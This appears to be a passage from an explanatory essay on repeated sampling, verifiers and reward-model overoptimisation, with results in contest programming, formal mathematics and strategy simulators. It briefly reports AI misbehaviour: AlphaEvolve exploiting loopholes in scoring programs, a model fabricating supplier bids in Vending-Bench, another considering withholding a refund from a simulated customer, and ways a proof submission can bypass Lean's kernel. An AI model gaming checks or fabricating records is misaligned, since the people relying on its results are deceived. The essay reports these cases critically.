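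Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this can come about even when a judge has no special blind spot. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the best score among the correct attempts and the best score among the wrong ones. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean matters most when n is small, but the spread matters more and more as n grows. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives a rough turning point:

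n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, accuracy turns at around seven attempts. If theirs is 1.25, it turns at around 3,000. Since small differences in spread move the turning point this much, a user can't guess it in advance.

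The formula also leaves out p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, which matters on hard problems. If p = 0.01, a hundred attempts contain about one correct answer and 99 wrong ones. The highest score among the 99 wrong answers will usually exceed the score of the correct one, even when the number of attempts is far below the turning point that the formula gives.

Yano and colleagues checked the theory by scoring Brown and colleagues' attempts with six reward models that rank near the top of a newer version of RewardBench. The data cover 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 attempts each. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With more attempts, accuracy rose more slowly than coverage, levelled off or fell, depending on the reward model and the problems.

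One proposed rule decides when to stop sampling. After at least 32 attempts, a program fits two bell curves to the judge's scores, treats the higher curve as the scores of correct answers, and stops once a formula predicts that more attempts will lower accuracy. Where accuracy would have fallen, the rule gave better results than plain best-of-N and used fewer attempts. Where accuracy was rising steadily, the rule didn't improve it. The rule assumes that the higher group of scores belongs to the correct answers, but on a problem where the judge is badly wrong, the user doesn't know whether it does.

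Over-optimisation also happens when the goal isn't a right or wrong answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it with a reward model that stood in for human judges. They called this the gold model, used its labels to train other reward models, and selected answers with those. The gold model's score then showed whether the answers had really improved. They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs before and after. For reinforcement learning, the true gain follows

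R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it was trained on. For best-of-N the formula has d in place of log d, so the gain is d(α − β·d), which rises to a maximum at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

This helps to explain why the gain usually declines slowly under best-of-N. The limit on the divergence means d is at most about 1.9 for 100 attempts and 2.9 for 10,000. If the gain peaks at 100 attempts, going to 10,000 loses only about a quarter of it. Gao and colleagues found that larger models gained less from selection but over-optimised by about the same amount.

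*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the general pattern for training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well there too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. But Yano and colleagues point out that a decline isn't inevitable. If correct answers dominate the very highest scores, accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, though usually much more slowly than with a perfect check.

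In practice, most of the gain comes early. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 collections of answers with verifier scores and found that the median best-of-N curve came within about three percentage points of its highest value by ten attempts. Measuring accuracy to within three points at every N up to 64 takes 192,000 answers with a standard design, even for only 100 questions. The paper's own method needed 79,133 on a new set of questions. A small decline after the peak of a published curve may therefore be noise, and so may the peak's exact location.

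Best-of-N can still be the better choice when only a few attempts are available. On Iyengar's software-repair data, submitting the highest-scoring repair beat every accept-or-reject threshold he tried, for all budgets from 2 to 16 attempts. His data also show a common mistake in rating judges, which is to pool repairs from different issues. The judge scored a random correct repair above a random wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different issues, but only 75% of the time within one issue. Part of its apparent skill was recognising easy issues, which doesn't help a user choose between attempts at the same one.

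### Asking several judges

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the majority verdict. This works well when the judges make different mistakes, but they all tend to accept plausible wrong answers. Iyengar counted 11,015 wrong answers to the 500 MATH problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. *When More Sampling Hurts* cites a study by Kohli of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

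Asking more judges usually raises the share of correct answers that the majority accepts. If most judges accept most of the wrong answers, it raises the share of wrong answers accepted as well. Iyengar proves that the precision ceiling falls exactly when the second share grows by a larger factor than the first:

f_k / f_1 > τ_k / τ_1

where k is the number of verdicts in the majority vote. A higher false positive rate alone isn't enough to lower the ceiling.

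In one example, each attempt has a 40% chance of being correct. Among the wrong answers, 60% each have a 75% chance of getting past a judge, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. One judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, while a very large panel deciding by majority accepts 60%, because it always passes the first group and never the second. The panel's effect on the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, depends on how the judges treat correct answers. If they always agree on correct answers and accept 90% of them, the panel accepts no more correct answers than one judge does, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer has a 60% chance with each judge, the panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

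Both situations occur in real data. On the 500 MATH problems, going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%. Nine verdicts lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, and verified success changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter and acceptance of correct answers rose by 7%. Nine verdicts raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions and verified success by 1.2 points with 4 attempts, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

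Estimating these gains from average error rates overstates them. On GPQA with 64 attempts, this method predicted a gain of 10 points, about twice the actual gain. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, which the averages hide. Iyengar got within 0.2 points of the actual gain by using the judges' measured behaviour on each question in a small labelled sample.

Verdicts also use computation that could go to more attempts. Iyengar counted each verdict as using the same computation as one attempt, and compared fixed numbers of verdicts per answer with the best split of the same budget. On the MATH problems, one verdict per answer came within 0.1 points of the best split, while nine fell 1.7 points short. On GPQA, one verdict fell 2.6 points short and nine fell 3.8 short, so the best number lay in between.

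## Results in programming and mathematics

Repeated attempts have had their most impressive results in contest programming, mathematical constructions and formal proofs. A computer can check answers in these fields, so choosing one doesn't require a vote or a learned judge. Developers seldom report their failures, so it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to repeated attempts and how much to better models.

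### Programming contests

In 2022, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each contest problem. Li and colleagues found that the example tests alone rejected about 99% of them. No program passed these tests on about one problem in ten, but on many others thousands did, far more than the ten AlphaCode could submit.

To choose its ten submissions, AlphaCode used a second model to write new inputs for each problem. The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, but the system only needed to compare the programs' outputs with each other. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. This amounts to a majority vote on what the programs do, with ten guesses instead of one, so a correct program is left out if too few others behave the same way.

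Google DeepMind built AlphaCode 2 on its Gemini models in 2023. According to its technical report, the system needed about 100 attempts per problem to match AlphaCode's results with a million. The better model and the better method for choosing among programs therefore had the same combined effect as making ten thousand times as many attempts, or about 13 bits of selection.

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, Google's solved 10, and the best human team solved 11. In OpenAI's entry, GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 of the problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. Google ran several Gemini agents that wrote programs, tested them, and revised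 them based on all the attempts so far.

ICPC judges tell entrants whether each submission passes and add a time penalty for wrong ones. On the hardest problem, OpenAI's system therefore got feedback from a nearly perfect verifier on eight failed programs before its ninth passed. Programmers fixing a new bug rarely have such a verifier. Neither company published how many attempts its system made or what they cost, so outsiders can't tell how much repeated sampling contributed.

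### Searching for better constructions

Some open mathematical problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a large set of points with a certain property. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, looks for such objects by writing programs that build them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*:

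1. A person writes a program that scores an object, and another that builds objects but has one function left to fill in.
2. FunSearch puts a few of its best versions of that function into a prompt and asks a language model for a better one.
3. It runs the new version and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or builds something that breaks the rules. Otherwise, it scores the result.
4. It adds the new version to its collection and goes back to step 2.

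FunSearch keeps several separate collections of programs and periodically restarts the weakest ones with programs from the others to avoid filling up with near-copies.

FunSearch's best-known result is a larger cap set in eight dimensions. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. The goal is to find a set with as many points as possible. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512, using about a million attempts by the language model.

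AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, uses the same kind of loop with stronger models and can rewrite whole programs. Its developers reported that it needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it for several. Often the model wrote a program that itself searched for constructions for a limited time, so one model call could lead to millions of checks that each took little compute.

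AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding loopholes in the scoring programs. One task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The first scoring program treated two distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny amount, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the corners in almost the same place. Tao recommends exact arithmetic and conservative scoring, and reports that writing a scoring program without loopholes takes considerable human effort.

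Loopholes in a verifier are worse than random errors because a search favours whatever scores highest, so a program that exploits a loophole goes into the next prompt as an example to improve on.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which a search for a single object cannot provide. For example, a computer can instantly confirm that no two different selections from 3, 5, 6 and 7 have the same sum. But in a problem that goes back to 1931, Paul Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be for sets of every size, and no finite list of examples can answer that.

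In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are both written as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of the proof against a few logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. The false positive rate f is therefore close to zero, and a user can draw any number of attempts without hitting a precision ceiling.

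Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list several ways a submission could still get around the kernel. It can use a debugging option that turns off the kernel's checks, assume the conjecture as an axiom, or redefine a word in the statement so that the statement becomes trivially true. To prevent this, they use a checker called Comparator, which compiles the submission in isolation, compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

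A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine belong to seven problems, only four of which are unambiguously solved. One of the others, number 741, is about the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Density has several definitions, and the answer depends on the definition. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version is still open.

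If a formal statement is easier than the intended one, Lean will still accept every correct proof of it, even though the proof is for the wrong problem. Making more attempts only produces such a proof sooner. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to compare the two statements, but only once per problem.

Requiring a formal proof also rejects some correct work. A model may have a valid argument but be unable to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on a known theorem missing from Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof that solved Erdős's unit distance problem, which is about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The later Lean version of the proof has 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive one deep result from scratch.

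### Two of 68 open problems

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. It responds to complaints that Tao made in a 2026 lecture. He said that companies announce AI successes in mathematics without the failures, and often leave out the cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 65 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He judged that a human solution to each of the 65 would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. These problems became 68 formal conjectures, because two of them split into several. One of those two asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes one conjecture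 for each.

To settle a conjecture, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It could run code, test its drafts in Lean, hand tasks to subagents and search 476,000 mathematics papers stored offline. An attempt here is therefore a long session with feedback, unlike the single answers that Brown and colleagues sampled.

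GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it settled five:

| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a set of n whole numbers whose selections all have different sums, the largest is at least a fixed fraction of 2^n | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
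| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if every finite part is very close to needing only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers involve many more than log n different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every rational growth rate in a certain range occurs for some two-colourable network | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

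Astra's success rate on problems 74 and 126 is clearly high, so one attempt at each would probably have been enough. Extra attempts mattered on problems 1, 548 and 571, where Astra failed at least as often as it succeeded. Astra completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 in total, and settled none of them.

A few failures are weak evidence about any one conjecture, but the 172 failures together are more informative. If Astra had a 2% chance on each attempt, it would fail 172 times in a row only about 3% of the time. This calculation slightly underestimates its chances because it leaves out the conjectures Astra settled. Still, Astra probably would not settle most of the 56 with a few more attempts at similar budgets.

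The later attempts also added less per dollar than the first run. Astra's price wasn't public at the time of the test, so the software calculated spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 before they stopped. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. At Astra's real prices, the first run cost about $37,000 and settled three conjectures, including problem 1. The later attempts cost about $180,000 more, for a total above $220,000, and settled only two more conjectures.

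Costs look much lower if a developer reports only successes. The cheapest successful attempts at each of the five conjectures cost $1,586 in total, less than 1% of what Epoch AI spent. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026) reports that the company spent less than $2,000 on each but did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi points out that a fair price would also include the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra.

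Successful attempts at the same problem sometimes use different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 and three among its four proofs of problem 126. Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families, each with a main result and related papers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time per result. The exceptions include a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers,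 can be zero.

The model's success rate is not 372 divided by 4,000, or about 9%, because a family can cover more than one problem and, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

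About 42% of the main results have a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the families in computer science, combinatorics and some neighbouring fields, and marks those with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems.

Some errors came to light within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected two related manuscripts. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly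 serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of the proofs, which Lean has not checked.

These counts don't give an error rate, because readers have examined only some of the papers closely. Mathematicians have confirmed even fewer. The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's release.

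### What became scarce

Formalising proofs used to be the obvious obstacle, but it is becoming a smaller one for companies with enough computing power. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution. Formalising every result in a large release is still a lot of work, though. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that OpenAI staff helped prepare the ten August manuscripts and formalise their proofs. Two months later, the company released more than 70 times as many manuscripts, most of them without a formal proof of the main result.

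A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

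Reading a proof takes far longer than checking it. One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation. The manuscript has a Lean proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper too badly written for anyone to get through without help from AI. She asked Astra what the paper claimed about one of its central constructions, and Astra pieced the claims together from all over the text. The proof also uses a new code unlike any that researchers had expected to work.

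A day after the release, Aaronson thought that people had understood almost none of the proofs. A mathematician reports in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and, as a journal editor, would have rejected it at once. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, according to Infobae.

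Problem 1 shows what readers can add. Astra's disproof builds a sequence of matrices and derives the sets of numbers from them. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found it more natural to see why it works that way. He and Adamczewski treat such accounts as placeholders until experts write proper papers. Lean had already confirmed the result, so this work doesn't make it more certain, but other mathematicians need it to apply the idea to new problems.

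Some proofs are not available to read. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe elementary particles. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a basic problem in logic, and released a public Lean proof. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are among the experts studying the disproof, and SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they don't want their participation to count as certification.

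Someone also has to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. But The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. His website had listed the problems as open only because he knew of no solution. Even real solutions can be minor. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

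Lean can't help with this, because it checks a trivial theorem and an important one in the same way. The problem may grow as models begin to choose their own questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspect the model came up with some of the questions in OpenAI's release, because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubt anyone at the company had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae. A model that both asks and answers questions could produce correct theorems faster than anyone could read them.

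### More attempts or a better model

FrontierMath Erdős gives the cleanest comparison, since all five models had one attempt per conjecture and the same nominal budget. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and the other models solved none, and repeated attempts make it unlikely that this difference was luck. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at problems 74 and 126, always for less than $300, while the other four models made eight attempts at the same two problems and failed every time. If each of those attempts had a 50% chance of success, all eight would fail about once in 256 cases. Nobody has published how many attempts the other models would need to succeed, or whether they could at all.

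The next model brought a larger gain than Astra's extra attempts. OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training a new model on 28 August, and that by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Astra had settled five of the 68 Erdős conjectures after more than $220,000 of attempts. Within two months of the benchmark's publication, the number solved by anyone had risen to 17, largely because of OpenAI's release.

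This comparison is less even because Epoch AI's count includes solutions by other people and systems. Astra also had to produce a formal proof within each attempt's budget, while OpenAI could formalise its results afterwards. OpenAI didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the results. If the claim is true, the gain comes almost entirely from the model, though even a single agent can try many approaches before it answers.

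OpenAI still used large-scale search for the hardest problem. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the Navier–Stokes solution took a large number of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing. The same internal model produced both this solution and the October papers, which suggests that using many agents can help solve problems just beyond what one agent can do.

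Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* suggests a limit to what repeated attempts alone can add. It pooled more than 120 runs by 2025 models, including 32 by GPT-5, on an older set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. It estimated that the share of problems solved by at least one run would level off below 70%, and found no sign that GPT-5 would solve many more with another 100 attempts. A year later, OpenAI said it had turned to open problems because its internal model's results on its existing mathematics benchmarks had reached their limit.

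## Strategy and other tasks whose results come late or cannot be scored

Strategy rarely comes with the quick checks that programming and mathematics have. According to Wei's verifier's law of 2025, AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five conditions for an easy check:

- *Objective:* everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- *Fast:* checking an answer takes seconds.
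- *Parallel:* many answers can go through the check at the same time.
- *Low noise:* the verdict closely follows the real quality of the answer.
- *Graded:* the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

The law is about training, but the same conditions determine how much a user can gain from many attempts. A slow check limits how many attempts can be checked. A noisy check accepts more wrong answers, which lowers the maximum precision. Without a graded score, the search can't identify nearly correct attempts to build on.

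Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. AI has solved most benchmarks, but this is therefore weak evidence about tasks that don't meet the conditions. *Benchmarking real work* makes a similar complaint about tests of long software tasks. It calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell whether it was reached. Its author thinks that real long projects contain more fuzzy work than the tests do.

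Strategy means choosing a course of action when the result depends on other people's actions and on events nobody controls. It is an extreme case because it usually fails several of Wei's conditions at once.

### Ways a check can be missing

Checking some answers takes about as much work as producing them. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of translation, where checking a translated paragraph properly would require the checker to translate it too. Similarly, a company with a thousand plans for entering a new market may have to pay analysts to research customers, rivals and costs for each one. More money would pay for more checks, so cost limits the number of attempts but doesn't make checking impossible.

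A company that enters a market may not know for years whether the decision was profitable, and spending more money doesn't shorten the wait. By then, the market may have changed so much that the same plan would no longer work.

The result of one negotiation is weak evidence about the quality of an offer, because a good offer can fail when the other side has run out of cash, and a poor one can succeed when the other side is in a hurry.

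An army can carry out a plan of attack only once, because afterwards the enemy knows about it. The outcome shows how that plan did but not how the rejected plans would have done.

There is no agreed standard for judging a research agenda. Two experts can read the same agenda, see the papers it produced, and still disagree ten years later about whether it was a good one, and more results don't necessarily settle the question.

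*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds tasks that are unsafe to verify. Its example is research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, where the direct test is to build such a system and see what happens. A plan for fighting a nuclear war is also unsafe to test directly.

Most strategic tasks have more than one of these problems:

| Task | What the result shows | When it arrives | What stays unknown |
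|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | Profit or loss | After years | How other plans would have done |
| Negotiation | The terms agreed, if any | After days or months | The best terms the other side would have accepted |
| Military plan | Victory or defeat | After the only attempt | How much was luck, and what the enemy would have done against another plan |
| Research agenda | Papers and later uses | After years or decades | Whether another agenda would have found more |

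Some answers can't be checked only because information is missing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a task "ideally verifiable" if an answer can be checked once the missing context is supplied, even if finding the answer or the context is hard. A buyer who knows the lowest price a seller will accept can check any offer in a second, so finding out that price may help more than drafting another thousand offers. But the success of a market entry depends partly on decisions that rivals haven't made yet, which research can't supply in advance.

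### Why board games are different

Chess and Go seem to be counterexamples. They involve an opponent and long plans, and a move may prove good or bad only fifty moves later, yet DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing millions of games against itself.

Board games avoid most of the problems above because a computer can use the rules to check exactly which moves are legal and who has won, with very little computation. It can also replay the game many times to average out noise. Suppose one chess opening wins 50% of games and another wins 55%. A standard test that detects this difference four times out of five needs about 1,560 games with each opening. A computer can play that many games overnight, but a company cannot repeat its first entry into a given market.

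Replays also help only if the player can learn from them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a test by two Epoch AI researchers on a complex board game. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down lessons from each game for later use, but they did no better even after 30 trials, which is more tries at the same situation than most strategists ever get. AlphaZero, by contrast, updated its parameters as it played and had far more games to learn from.

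### Simulators

A simulator is the obvious substitute for replaying the real world. It checks attempts quickly and in parallel, gives graded scores, and allows any number of retries. But it differs from the real world, and a search favors plans that benefit from the differences.

A simple model shows how much an imperfect simulator reduces the gain from trying many plans. Suppose each plan's true value and simulator score both follow bell curves, with correlation r. If the user picks the highest-scoring of N independent plans, its true value is on average r × m standard deviations above that of an average plan, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve.

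| Plans compared | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0.6 | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

With r = 0.3, picking the best of a thousand plans in the simulator gains 0.97 standard deviations on average, slightly less than the 1.03 gained by picking the best of four with a perfect check. The winning plan's simulator score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan will probably do worse than its score suggests. The gain also depends on how much the plans differ in quality, and a thousand near-copies from one model may differ very little.

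This model is optimistic because it assumes the simulator's errors are no worse for extreme plans than for ordinary ones. AlphaEvolve's polygon with many corners in almost the same place shows that a search can find inputs that a scoring program gets wrong.

Business simulations can reward behavior that might fail in a real business. In Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, and another language model plays the suppliers. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, point out that such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average final balance of $11,182 over a simulated year, and had fabricated supplier bids along the way. A real supplier might check such a bid, or stop dealing with a customer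 who invents them.

An agent may also behave differently because it knows the world is simulated. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, Vending-Bench co-creator Petersson described a case in which Anthropic's Fable model considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. A search that keeps only the run with the highest final balance would not check how the agent made the money.

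CEO-Bench tries to close these loopholes by using fixed rules for almost everything. An agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left at the end. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied the 26 customer groups are or how much they are willing to pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and simulated social media. Mistakes often show up only weeks later, as cancelled subscriptions or a worse reputation.

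The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most of the 14 models tested did badly and many went bankrupt. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best runs with more money than they started with, but none made a profit consistently over three runs. A simple rule-based program with no language model beat them all. The results suggest that current models are weak at this kind of task even when the final result can be scored perfectly.

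Repeated attempts would probably raise those scores, since one good run out of three was enough to put a model on the list of three. But the scores would then be a misleading guide to what a company could do. With the same random seed, market research in CEO-Bench always uncovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever else the agent does. An agent that picked the best of a thousand runs on one seed would choose a plan that suits that particular sequence of events, using hindsight that no real manager has. Testing each plan on many seeds reduces this problem, but the rules of the simulated market stay the same.

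War games have the same weakness, because umpires or written rules decide the outcome of a battle. In 1981, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won a national tournament of a science-fiction naval game with a fleet of slow, heavily armed ships that it had designed by simulating many battles. The fleet's success under that game's rules is not evidence that it would work in a real battle.

Simulators are most useful where people know the rules of the real system well. Engineers can simulate a bridge under load and compare the result with real bridges. A simulated rival company is much harder to validate, because people in the real company may react to a new plan in ways not found in past data.

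### Forecasts scored later

Another substitute is to have a human or machine forecaster predict how each plan would turn out, and to trust forecasters who have been right before. The forecasts come quickly and can be scored once the outcomes are known. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.09, and one who gave it 80% scores 0.64.

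Kirgis and colleagues provide a small example of experts forecasting an experiment in their own field that would finish within weeks. Before testing whether AI agents could do original research, they surveyed twelve of their coauthors about the results. The median probability that the agents' papers would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and the papers were rejected. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and the agents got past almost every technical obstacle. Seven of eleven expected them to manipulate or cherry-pick results, but a review of the logs found no significant cheating of this kind.

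Building a track record takes many such questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred independent events, about 70 will happen, with a standard deviation of about five. A hundred results are barely enough to tell this forecaster from one whose 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time. That many results can be collected quickly from questions that resolve within a week, but it takes years for questions about market entries.

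The larger problem is that a strategist needs conditional forecasts, such as the company's probable market share if it chooses a given plan. If a model writes a thousand plans and the company carries out one, nobody can score the forecasts for the other 999. The company chose the plan with the most attractive forecast, so that forecast is probably too high, for the same reason that the winning plan's score in a simulator is. A forecaster with a good record on short-term questions may still rank plans better than chance. How much better depends on how well skill at predicting next month carries over to judging plans whose results arrive in five years.

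### Splitting a plan into checkable parts

A plan for entering a market contains claims that someone can check now, such as the size of the market, the rules for importing the product and the price of the nearest competitor. Checking each claim separately lets the user discard plans that rest on false ones, just as checks on intermediate steps make long tasks feasible.

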